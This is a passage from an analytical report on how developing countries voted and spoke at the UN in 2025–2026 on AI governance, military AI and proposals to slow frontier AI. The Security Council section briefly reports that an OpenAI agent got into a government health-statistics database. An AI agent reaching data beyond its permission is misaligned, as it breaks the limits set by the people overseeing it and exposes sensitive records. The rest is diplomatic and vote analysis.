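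The American delegate said the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle the development" of technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. This was a complaint that international rules would hold developers back, and it came from the government of the leading AI power. If such rules were a way for leading countries to stop others from catching up, one would expect the complaint to come from the countries that are behind.

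Uruguay replied for the G77, which regretted the vote and wanted "comprehensive international frameworks" for AI, provided they upheld national sovereignty. The Americans had also objected "with sovereignty in mind", but they opposed any UN role, which the G77 would accept on that condition. A developing country could later use the same condition to refuse a foreign inspector or a licence issued abroad, though the Group did not go that far. Its requests to the panel largely repeated those of 2025, and China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

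Only 121 of the UN's 193 members voted in February, so the vote was probably not the near-unanimous endorsement by developing countries that these speeches suggest. China and 42 other governments outside the G77 backed the panel in that day's speeches, either directly or through another speaker. If all 43 voted yes, then at most 74 of the 132 developing countries did too, and at least 56 did not vote.

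Missing a vote is poor evidence of opposition. Some missions are too small to cover every meeting, and a country that owes two full years of UN contributions loses its vote. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to bring their debts below that threshold. Delegations also sometimes miss a vote by accident. After a 2025 vote on information technology for development, Micronesia, Nepal and Serbia told the United Nations that they had meant to vote yes.

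The vote was on whether to appoint 40 named people to a panel that does not prescribe policy. Governments could support the list whether they wanted frontier models tested or opposed testing, so the vote does not show their positions on safety limits. It is still some evidence that developing countries are not generally suspicious of safety work, because the panel will report on risks and Paraguay was the only developing country that voted against letting it start.

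### Russia's draft in the Second Committee

The November vote took place in the Second Committee, where all UN members negotiate economic and development texts before they go to the full Assembly. The committee approved Russia's draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relied on the UN's press release. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) and other Russian reports gave the same votes for and against but 42 abstentions, which would mean fifteen countries were absent rather than ten. EconoTimes dated the vote to 25 November, but Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) appeared shortly before midnight New York time on the 24th, so the committee must have voted by then.

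Kommersant named Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as Russia's co-sponsors. All but Belarus belong to the G77. Russia was starting with far fewer sponsors than the 143 that China's 2024 resolution on capacity-building had finished with.

The draft has 13 paragraphs and leaves out military AI. Its stated purpose was to review the first year of the panel and the Dialogue and confirm governments' support for both, according to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). It affirms the UN's central role in discussions of AI and stresses technology transfer, stronger technological capacity, linguistic and cultural diversity, "digital sovereignty" and a narrower digital divide. It includes the usual sentence on respecting human rights throughout an AI system's life. It also calls on states to prevent a few countries and corporations from monopolising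 AI, according to RT's *Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ в комитете Генассамблеи ООН* (2026).

These accounts of the draft describe no measure to slow, test, license or forbid a frontier model, so the draft belongs with the texts that don't address safety limits.

The governments that voted no mostly complained about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Britain pointed out that the text lacked consensus. The United States objected to the substance, saying that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. This may have been about open-source AI, because RAPSI reported that some governments had complained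 during the talks that it was getting too much attention. Russia said it had removed the most contentious passages.

Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, came closer than any developing country quoted in these reports to accusing rich countries of using safety rules to hold others back. He said that the draft's supporters wanted to build their digital future without a few states and corporations dictating to them, and he accused Western governments of using pretexts to delay decisions on sharing technology. But his complaint was that others would not share their technology, and he did not say that a safety rule was the pretext. Russia is also outside the G77 and under Western sanctions, so it has its own grievances.

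Cuba's remark was closer to what the bloc usually says. The Cuban delegate wanted developing countries to have a meaningful part in creating AI, using it and setting its rules.

### At least 56 developing countries held back

The draft received 79 yes votes, including Mexico's and presumably those of Russia and Belarus, which had sponsored it. None of these three countries belongs to the G77, so at most 76 yes votes came from the bloc's 132 members apart from China. At least 56 of them (42%) therefore voted no, abstained or stayed away.

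Few of the 56 can have voted no. The no voters EconoTimes named total 36 if all 27 EU members voted together, and Paraguay is the only developing country among them. The other 21 no votes could in theory all have come from the 22 remaining countries outside the G77. But those 22 include Kazakhstan, Serbia and Türkiye, and it would be surprising if all three sided with Washington against Moscow. So a few more developing countries probably joined Paraguay, and most of the rest abstained or were absent.

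EconoTimes reported a reason for only one abstaining country, Zambia, which said that developing and least developed countries had no secured resources to participate meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue. Zambia and China lead a UN group on AI capacity-building, so Zambia is unlikely to have thought the draft asked for too much. It seems to have wanted funding in addition to the draft's text.

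The draft's contents probably don't explain most of the dozens of abstentions, since the G77 has repeatedly asked for technology transfer, capacity-building and a central UN role. Russia's sponsorship is a more likely reason. In 2024 none of the countries with embassies in Taipei sponsored China's AI resolution, and many governments have at least as much reason to avoid associating themselves with Russia. Others may have agreed with Mexico, which voted yes but asked that everyone respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Governments that had spent eight months negotiating those mandates may not have wanted to reopen them in a divided committee.

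Comparisons with other votes help rule out a general quarrel in the committee as the reason for the split on AI. The session was contentious, with 12 of the 13 texts going to a recorded vote, but on the same day 134 countries supported a text on trade and development, 55 more than supported the one on AI. In the 2025 vote on information technology for development, only Argentina and the United States voted no and only Israel abstained. Zambia voted yes that time.

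A bloc statement hides this sort of disagreement. In February the G77 made a joint statement on AI governance, but in November its members could not agree on a text that repeated much of it. They split over the draft's sponsor and timing, and perhaps over who would pay. The draft did not cover safety, so there is no sign that they split over that.

Russia's draft is not yet a resolution, as the full Assembly was due to consider it in December 2026. Governments can change their votes before then, but they seldom do so in large numbers. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that two 2025 texts on military AI received 166 and 115 yes votes in committee. They gained only one and three more, respectively, in the Assembly. The Assembly will probably pass Russia's draft with much the same split as in committee.

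### Where the Assembly has voted on limits

Military use is the only area of AI where the General Assembly regularly votes on restraint. Three resolutions from December 2025 are the most useful because the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists every country that voted against them and, for two of them, every country that abstained.

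| Vote | Yes–no–abstained | What the text did | Developing countries named as voting no | Developing countries named as abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Urged work on the elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations | Burundi, North Korea | Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Arranged talks in Geneva | Burundi, North Korea | Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |
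| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | Demanded human control | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, North Korea | Not named |
| Scientific Panel, February 2026 | 117–2–2 | Appointed 40 experts | Paraguay | Tunisia |
| Russian draft, November 2026 | 79–57–47 | Backed the UN's role and help for developing countries | Paraguay | Zambia |

At least 110 of the 132 developing countries (83%) voted in December 2025 for the UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding each time. This minimum assumes that all sixteen UN members that did not vote were developing countries. By the same calculation, at least 110 voted for the resolution on military AI. China abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution.

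Support for restraint on autonomous weapons also predated the 2025 votes. A year earlier, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to set up new talks on these weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024).

The votes suggest that developing countries do not resist limits on AI as such. A treaty on autonomous weapons would constrain the most advanced armies, but it would also stop Chad or Bolivia from building the same weapons in 2040. A government that objected on principle to giving up a technology before it had the chance to build it could have abstained, as Iran and Saudi Arabia did.

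However, the comparison with frontier AI is limited. Few governments expect autonomous weapons to improve their farming or health care, and many fear being attacked with them. A poor country would give up much less by forgoing such weapons than by accepting a rule that delayed its own AI companies, so it could consistently support a ban on autonomous weapons and oppose licensing for frontier AI. These resolutions are also not safety limits in the sense used here, because they concern the use of AI in weapons, not the development or release of frontier models.

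The nuclear resolution has the strongest wording of the three. The Assembly "demanded" that humans keep control over the systems that command nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted no: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Governments that the rule would bind were far more likely to oppose it than governments it would not affect. Self-interest probably also helps explain the large majorities on the other two texts. If so, most developing countries would have few objections to a limit that applied only to the largest frontier models, at least while companies from other countries were building them.

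The five sponsors of Russia's November draft were less supportive of restraint. Russia and North Korea voted against all three military texts. Nicaragua abstained on the texts on autonomous weapons and military AI, while Belarus voted against the autonomous weapons text and abstained on the military AI text. Burkina Faso was the only sponsor that did not oppose or abstain on either of those two texts.

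The United States also changed its position, supporting a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposing a similar one in 2025. It warned of "centralized control over a critical technology", as Klare reported. Three months later, it made much the same complaint about the Scientific Panel, which has no military remit.

Yes votes on autonomous weapons overstate how many governments want to start writing a treaty. By September 2026, 76 states had said they supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), less than half of the 164 that had voted for the resolution nine months before. Some of the others may be waiting for the preparatory talks to finish, but voting for talks meant to lead to negotiations is easier than committing to negotiate.

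In November the states that belong to the UN convention on inhumane weapons met in Geneva to decide what to do next. Guterres asked them for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Many countries wanted a treaty, but the meeting ended on 21 November with an agreement to talk for two more years (AP, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and noted that the agreement left open whether any future rules would be legally binding.

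## What governments said when slowing frontier AI was proposed in 2026

In September 2026, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the UN Security Council that pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier AI, "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Of the developing countries' UN speeches that journalists collected that month, Dar's came closest to the charge that rich countries want AI limits to keep poorer ones from catching up. In the same speech, he asked for guardrails and said that humans must be able to limit how fast AI's capabilities grow.

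The proposal to slow frontier AI tested governments more than the earlier declarations had, because those required almost nothing of the countries that signed them. A slowdown might one day apply to a company in Karachi or Lagos, or delay a model that a hospital there wanted to use, so a government that feared exclusion now had a reason to say so.

### The proposals in front of the Council

Company heads had backed a slowdown earlier in the month, and AI was a common topic during the General Assembly's high-level week. Of the 194 statements in the General Debate, 128 raised it, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). These figures don't show what governments thought about AI, since a president who promised AI tutors in every school would count the same as one who wanted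 to stop the next training run.

France held the Security Council's presidency that month and called a ministerial meeting for 23 September. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. That day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that executives from three AI companies briefed the Council amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves.

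The invited speakers made fairly concrete proposals. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, called for governments to license frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people could align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to evaluate frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Licensing is a safety limit, and so is Altman's condition if a government enforces it.

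The Council's permanent members disagreed. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, said that AI's capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. He also warned against letting international dialogue "drift toward global governance". President Trump dismissed concerns about AI's risks as a "hoax".

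The United States, the leading AI power, rejected international rules, as it had when it voted against the Scientific Panel in February. Some American AI companies, a Canadian scientist and the French foreign minister argued for such rules. If a minister from a developing country suspected a plot behind these calls, the companies or Europe would have been more plausible suspects than the US government.

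### What Dar said about pacing

Pakistan held an elected seat on the Council, so Dar spoke in the same meeting as Bengio and the executives. The fullest account is Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). Dar said the top priority was to keep human judgement and control at every stage of designing, developing and integrating AI. In Geo News' paraphrase, he said humans must remain in control of how AI systems are built and of "limiting the speed and nature of their future capabilities".

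That sounds like support for pacing, but Dar may have meant only that people, and not AI systems that redesign themselves, should decide how fast AI develops. People could then still decide to go fast.

Other parts of the speech were more supportive of limits. Dar said that guardrails, regulations and governance frameworks were necessary. He welcomed the recognition that no single company or country could manage the risks alone, and that competitive pressure was driving a race that nobody could win safely, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026). Pakistan would have had little reason to agree that the race was unsafe if it thought the danger was a pretext. Jahangir and Hendrix say in their introduction that Pakistan "backed" calls to pace frontier AI, but later say only that it takes those calls seriously. The later description fits the reported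 remarks better, since Dar endorsed no particular slowdown.

Dar then warned that if a few actors set the pace of frontier AI while restrictions held others back, the gaps between countries would grow and safety work could become a way to exclude countries from the technology. Because everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, Dar said, decisions about managing them "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals".

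Geo News included the "if" in Dar's warning. The Express Tribune's shorter report left it out, so Dar said without condition that divides "would aggravate" and that a safety agenda "would turn into" exclusion. Someone who read only that version would conclude that Pakistan had made the ladder-pulling charge outright. In the longer version, he described one way that pacing could go wrong, which could be avoided by changing who decides and whom the restrictions bind.

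Dar's remedy fits the longer version. He wanted states to use open, representative forums under the UN, with universal participation, to settle questions about developing and deploying AI. He also praised WAICO, the Chinese-led organisation that Pakistan helped to found. The accounts of his speech do not report that he asked to exempt late developers or demanded that pacing be abandoned.

The speech therefore counts as conditional support for safety limits. It meets the strict test for that label because Dar attached his condition to the limit itself. The label is still a judgement, and a reader who takes the praise for caution as diplomatic courtesy and the warning as the real message would call the speech an objection to limits as a form of exclusion.

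### When a slowdown would shut others out

Dar's warning is more convincing against some designs for a slowdown than others. Suppose the leading companies train models with 100 units of computing power and a company in Pakistan uses one.

- A cap of 100 units on every training run would stop the leaders, while the Pakistani company could keep growing. If it quadrupled its computing power each year, it would reach the cap in less than four years.
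- A rule that let every developer double its computing power once a year would look perfectly fair, and the Pakistani company would stay a hundred times behind for as long as the rule lasted.
- A freeze on everyone at their present level would preserve the same gap.
- A licence for runs above ten units, open only to companies with an approved safety record, would let the leaders continue and stop the newcomer at ten.

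The licence is the clearest example of what Dar feared, and the cap is nearly the opposite. The two middle cases are more awkward because they treat all developers identically but still keep late developers behind. The G77's leaders had said at Kampala that nobody should force identical obligations on unequal participants, and a doubling rule would do that.

Pakistan has made a similar argument about nuclear weapons before. It has long resisted negotiating a treaty to end the production of fissile material for them because it believes a halt would lock in India's larger stocks. A worldwide freeze on frontier training would likewise lock in the lead of the countries that are ahead. This precedent makes it more likely that Dar's worry was Pakistan's own rather than borrowed from China, though the two governments could easily share it.

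It is less clear whether Dar meant "restrictions" as safety limits, such as a licence, or as technology restrictions, such as export controls on chips. A slowdown might need both, because governments that agreed to a pace would want to know that nobody was secretly training a bigger model, and the supply of advanced chips is the easiest thing to watch or withhold. Bengio had told the Council a year earlier that researchers were working on ways to verify AI agreements through software and hardware, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). If the leading countries enforced a slowdown by refusing chips to everyone outside their agreement, a complaint about export controls would also be a complaint about the safety limit. Governments could reduce that problem by letting any country that accepted inspections buy the chips.

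### Countries that wanted a part in writing the rules

The Democratic Republic of Congo also had a seat on the Council, and its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, spoke at the same session. She said that developing countries must not end up as "mere users" of technology that others design, and should not simply receive standards they had too small a part in creating, according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News.

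Wagner was complaining about how governments make standards. She did not say that a standard on frontier AI would shut Congo out. Her first remark does go beyond asking for a seat, since a country that designs its own technology needs the freedom to build it. But she didn't blame safety rules for the current lack of Congolese designers, and no such rule was in force at the time.

Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, told the General Debate that "the digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide". She supported the Global Dialogue and the proposed fund for capacity-building. She linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt, of which her country is the world's largest producer. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, made a similar link the next day. He said Africa "must have a stake in shaping the rules" on how AI is developed and deployed, and he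 wanted more of the continent's minerals processed at home.

The minerals give these two governments something to bargain with, which most of the G77 lacks. In the remarks that Jahangir and Hendrix collected, neither minister threatened to withhold the minerals. Both seem to have wanted a larger share of the industry and more say in decisions, which a government can want whether frontier models advance quickly or slowly.

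South Africa also shows that a speech about participation reveals little about a government's position on safety limits. Three days before Lamola spoke, President Ramaphosa had backed the Finnish and Norwegian call for mandatory testing, but nothing in Lamola's quoted remarks indicates this. Congo, or any other government that speaks about participation, could likewise strongly support limits or dislike them.

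The prime minister of Bangladesh, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access to modern technologies. He did not want today's digital divide to become "tomorrow's artificial intelligence divide". Mia Mottley of Barbados said that AI would affect every state and so "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". She did not say in that passage what the rules should restrict, but two months later she wanted her government to have a kill switch for frontier companies' models.

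President Erdoğan of Türkiye, one of the borderline cases, wanted a UN convention on AI and called a common legal framework "long overdue". A convention binds the states that join it, so he asked for a stronger form of rule than most speakers did. He did not say what it should contain, and a treaty on AI could deal only with privacy or only with access.

Governments whose main worry is poverty could object that slowing frontier AI would delay growth. Dunya News cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years under the right conditions. Even if all of that gain depended on new frontier models and arrived evenly, a one-year delay would leave the region's economy only about 0.4% smaller at any point in the decade. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because clinics, for example, can use existing models, and the same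 report lists electricity, connectivity and skills as the gaps to close first. None of the quoted speakers from Congo, Bangladesh, Barbados or South Africa said that a slowdown would reduce their countries' growth.

Seven G77 members other than China sat on the Council in 2026. Besides Pakistan and Congo, they were Bahrain, Colombia, Liberia, Panama and Somalia. Bahrain's foreign minister had backed mandatory tests two days before the meeting, so its position is fairly clear. The other four got little attention abroad. Xinhua's Chinese-language report, for example, describes the positions of the five permanent members but not those of any elected member.

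### Nigeria and India lean against limits

Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, read out President Tinubu's statement on 24 September, including the refusal to surrender the country's technological future "to paranoia". He accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but said they could also use it to transform healthcare, education, agriculture, government and the economy. The news site NigerianEye read the passage as being about safety and put it first in its headline, *AI safety, climate finance, UNSC seat… key takeaways from Nigeria's UNGA address* (2026).

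Shettima complained that people exaggerate the danger. The ladder-pulling charge is different, because someone who makes it may think the danger is real but object to how the rules share the burden. The word "surrender" hints that Nigeria could lose something, but to fear rather than to a richer country. He was not hostile to international institutions either. Near the start of the speech, he told delegates that the session had a duty to restore trust in those institutions (Premium Times, *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)*, 2026).

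His examples also give reason to doubt that the line expresses opposition to pacing. Farming advice and lessons for schoolchildren rarely need a model more powerful than those that already exist. Slowing frontier development would not affect those uses unless companies also withdrew or restricted models they had already released.

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, was more careful and did not criticise any rule or accuse anyone. He spoke of "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models and deployment strategies in line with national goals. He also said AI would be part of India's partnerships with the Global South.

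India would find it harder to reconcile this right with pacing than with testing. A company that fails a test can fix its model and try again, but a freeze or a doubling rule would make an Indian company wait even if its model were safe. A cap set well above India's present level, however, would hardly affect it for years. So Jaishankar's principle could become an objection to some slowdowns, but only once somebody proposes one that binds India.

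Russia's delegate made a similar argument in the Council. He said that each state should decide its own controls on AI and that any dialogue should rest on consensus. A large country that supports this principle may want to regulate strictly in its own way, or it may want to avoid regulation altogether. India's minister complained at Bletchley in 2023 that governments had let innovation get ahead of regulation, which suggests that India would accept strict rules if it wrote them itself.

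### Argentina objects to regulation itself

President Javier Milei of Argentina made the most hostile speech of the eight. He said that if governments controlled innovation in AI, a few people would hold "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He promised not to regulate pre-emptively, and said companies operating with AI agents would have limited liability and tax incentives in Argentina.

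The two sides in Milei's sentence are officials and everybody else, in any country. Quoted alone, the line about limiting what everyone else can create could be mistaken for the ladder-pulling charge, in which the two sides are countries that already have frontier AI and countries that want it. A Californian company that had to wait for a licence from Sacramento would be a victim on Milei's account but a beneficiary according to the ladder-pulling charge.

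The speakers would probably not all object to a limit that bound only the leading American and Chinese companies. Milei presumably would, since he opposes giving any government the power to impose one. Dar would have much less to object to if other countries had a part in the decision. Jaishankar would have no obvious complaint, as India could keep developing its own models. Shettima's position would depend on whether he thought the limit would deprive Nigerians of useful tools.

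Argentina also has its own interest in light regulation. A country that offers low taxes and limited liability while others tighten their rules may attract the leading companies and their data centres. Argentina would be competing for those companies' investment rather than trying to catch up with them. Its position is close to that of the United States, as it was in the 2025 vote on information technology for development.

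### The speeches by country

The table classifies each government's speech under one of the four readings. The column on rules lists leanings too general to count, such as wanting a treaty without saying what it should contain.

| Country | Speaker | Main point | Attitude to rules in general | Reading on safety limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Foreign minister, Security Council | Limit the speed of AI, but not as gatekeeping | Wants guardrails agreed at the UN | Supports them on conditions |
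| DR Congo | Foreign minister, Security Council | Not "mere users"; a part in standards | Accepts them if it helps to write them | Says nothing about them |
| DR Congo | Prime minister | No "intelligence divide"; minerals | Backs the Global Dialogue | Says nothing about them |
| Bangladesh | Prime minister | Technology transfer, skills, affordable access | Not stated | Says nothing about them |
| Barbados | Prime minister | Rules that every state can shape | In favour | Says nothing about them |
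| South Africa | Foreign minister | An African stake in the rules; minerals | In favour | Says nothing about them |
| Nigeria | Vice president | No surrender "to paranoia" | Leans against | Says nothing about them |
| India | Foreign minister | Each nation's right to its own models | Prefers national rules | Says nothing about them |
| Argentina | President | No pre-emptive regulation | Against | Says nothing about them |
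| Türkiye (outside the G77) | President | A UN convention on AI | In favour of a treaty | Says nothing about them |
| China (separate case) | Ambassador, Security Council | Equal weight to development and security | In favour of cooperation | Says nothing about them |

Milei falls under "says nothing" because he named no rule such as a licence for frontier models in the quoted passage, though he would obviously vote against one. By the same standard, general praise for "safe and trustworthy AI" does not count as support. Relaxing the standard in both cases would move Argentina, and probably Nigeria, into opposition. Neither country would belong under "objects to them as exclusion", because neither said that limits shut out late developers.

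Eight governments are a small sample of the G77, and Jahangir and Hendrix chose them partly because they had something distinctive to say about AI. A random selection from the 128 statements would probably contain fewer striking lines and more requests for training and data centres. The short quotations are another weakness, because a journalist can change a government's apparent position by leaving out one clause, as the two reports of Dar's speech show.

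### The Council's earlier meetings on AI

The Council had held three other formal meetings on AI. Britain convened the first in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea held the third in September 2025, as an open debate where countries outside the Council could also speak.

The Council's membership changes too often for these meetings to show how one government's views developed. Pakistan took its seat in January 2025, after the first two meetings. India has not been a member since 2022, so it could speak only at the open debate. No African country was a member for all four meetings. Ghana, Gabon and Mozambique held the African seats in 2023, and by 2026 Congo, Liberia and Somalia held them.

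The subject also changed. In 2024 and 2025 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and false information in wartime, and asked for a ban on autonomous weapons. He also warned in 2024 that a world of AI "haves and have nots" would be permanently unstable. He recalled welcoming calls from some governments in 2023 for a new UN body to help govern AI, but nobody had yet proposed a slowdown to the Council.

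Exclusion came up in these meetings, often raised by the invited scientists. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, came nearest to the ladder-pulling charge in December 2024. According to the United Nations transcript, he told the Council that many governments could not accept a handful of companies controlling what their citizens read and see, and he asked countries to align their regulations so that they did not hinder open-source models. He also said that there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk. In effect, LeCun was worried about rules that would hold back latecomers, but his employer was one of the richest AI developers in the world and gave its own models away. His remarks show that the idea was circulating in the Council well before September 2026, and that others besides developing countries could introduce it.

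At the 2025 debate, Yejin Choi of Stanford University said that when only a few have the resources to build AI, "we really leave the rest of the world waiting at the door". South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, feared a "silicon curtain" between countries. Both blamed this divide on unequal resources. Choi wanted smaller models that need less data, and shared public computers, neither of which would have required loosening safety rules.

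Bengio also spoke at that debate. He supported international "red lines" against unacceptable risks and wanted governments to make sure that nobody used AI to gain an unfair advantage over other nations. Limits on AI, though vague ones, had therefore come up in the Council a year before pacing did. The advice from Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, was for living with powerful AI rather than slowing it down. He foresaw a flood of "super-powerful AI" and said that the only way forward was "resilience", according to the United Nations.

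### Whether the charge appeared once limits became concrete

The timing fits the idea that governments complain about limits only when they face one. At Bletchley and Seoul, where nobody proposed an enforceable rule, ministers from developing countries asked for skills, technology and a larger part in drafting. The BRICS leaders warned in 2025 against using technical standards to keep developing economies out of markets, and the G77 raised concerns in May 2026 about standards beyond its members' means, but both were talking about standards in general. Dar mentioned safety and exclusion in the same sentence in the month that pacing became a serious proposal.

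But one speech is weak evidence of a pattern. If the prospect of a limit had brought out a grievance that developing countries had kept to themselves, several of them should have voiced it that week. Instead, the speeches from Congo, Bangladesh, Barbados and South Africa closely resembled what developing countries were saying in 2023, when Paula Ingabire of Rwanda said at Bletchley that Africans should produce AI as well as consume it. Five G77 governments responded to the same events in 2026 by asking for mandatory tests.

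Dar's warning may also have come in September 2026 partly because more delegations were talking about AI. The number that mentioned it rose from five to 128 in four years, and with an increase that large, nearly every opinion about AI will turn up more often, including the ladder-pulling charge.

Pakistan's next speech on the subject gives some support to the first explanation. Its ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, addressed a Council debate on emerging technologies and conflict on 25 November, according to the date in Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). He asked for military restraint, human control over nuclear weapons, and a complete ban on aiming AI at the systems that command them. He also repeated Dar's request for forums open to every country, almost word for word. The account contains no warning about gatekeeping and no complaint that other countries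 had a head start. The restraint on weapons he asked for would also bind Pakistan, which is a nuclear-armed state.

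## Who is missing from the official record, and what scholars and civil society add

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) reports that 118 of the UN's 193 member states belonged to none of seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN in 2024. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, whose experts served in a personal capacity, wrote the report. Nearly all of the 118 are developing countries. People make the ladder-pulling charge on behalf of developing countries, but most of those governments had signed nothing that could confirm or refute it.

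### How the advisory body counted

A country counted as taking part if its government had endorsed an initiative's text. Belonging to the European Union or the African Union was not enough. The seven initiatives were:

- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
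- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024)

The G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) took part in all seven. No other country could have done so, because the sample includes the G7's own statement. The figure of 118 is more informative, although it partly measures who was invited. Britain chose which countries to invite to Bletchley, and a country cannot join the G20 just by signing up.

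| UN regional group | Members | In none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 (89%) |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 (81%) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 (4%) |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

Latin America did a little better than Africa, probably because the OECD's principles are open to non-members. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) lists eight countries in the region that belong to the OECD or adhere to its principles, the same number that the advisory body found in at least one initiative.

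The sample leaves out regional texts, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. It also includes nothing led by China. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that about 40 states, mostly from the Global South, attended workshops under China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and that around 100 sent representatives to its group on capacity-building. Attending a workshop is a much weaker commitment than endorsing a text, but these states took some part in AI diplomacy.

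The advisory body thought the absence of 118 countries had affected what the initiatives covered. It noted that the initiatives paid little attention to access to computing power, training data, capacity-building, discrimination against marginalised groups and AI in armed conflict. It also argued that any future ban on dangerous kinds of AI would be enforceable only if countries everywhere accepted it. On that view, leaving countries out is a problem for safety limits as well as for fairness.

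### What later texts changed

The advisory body expected its analysis to be out of date within months, but nobody appears to have published a new count. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) still used the figures of seven and 118 more than a year later. It added that only six of the 40 countries it surveyed had signed all five main declarations on AI safety.

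The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 has done the most to change who is missing from the official record. By 24 February, 91 countries and international organisations had joined it, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The earlier count included only 75 countries, so if nearly all of the 91 are countries, at least a dozen must be new. Guatemala, one of the last three to join, is probably among them. But DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) points out that the declaration does not mention the UN's Scientific Panel or Global Dialogue. A country that joined only this declaration therefore gained no link to those bodies, in which every UN member may take part.

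Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the July 2026 Dialogue as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN members. About 30 of them did not send a delegation.

Participation has grown much less in texts that would limit frontier AI. Five G77 members backed the Finnish and Norwegian call for mandatory testing at the call's launch, and only two of them, Bahrain and South Africa, had not signed at Bletchley. By contrast, ten African states helped to found China's AI organisation, WAICO, although only six had joined any of the seven earlier initiatives.

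Africa played an even smaller part in the Council of Europe's convention, the only binding treaty among the seven. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), eleven countries from outside the Council helped negotiate it, none of them African. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee only in 2025, after governments had settled the text. Okolo and Raji object to this practice of asking developing countries to sign agreements that others have drafted.

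### Scholars who want these countries to care about frontier risk

In 2023, Abungu and colleagues challenged the assumption that developing countries can only watch while others decide how to prevent an AI catastrophe. They gave four reasons why such countries could matter:

1. Companies might train highly capable models on computers located there. India had built 18 supercomputers under one national programme, and four of them ranked among the world's 500 fastest.
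2. Developers pay workers in some of these countries to rate models' answers, and use the ratings in training.
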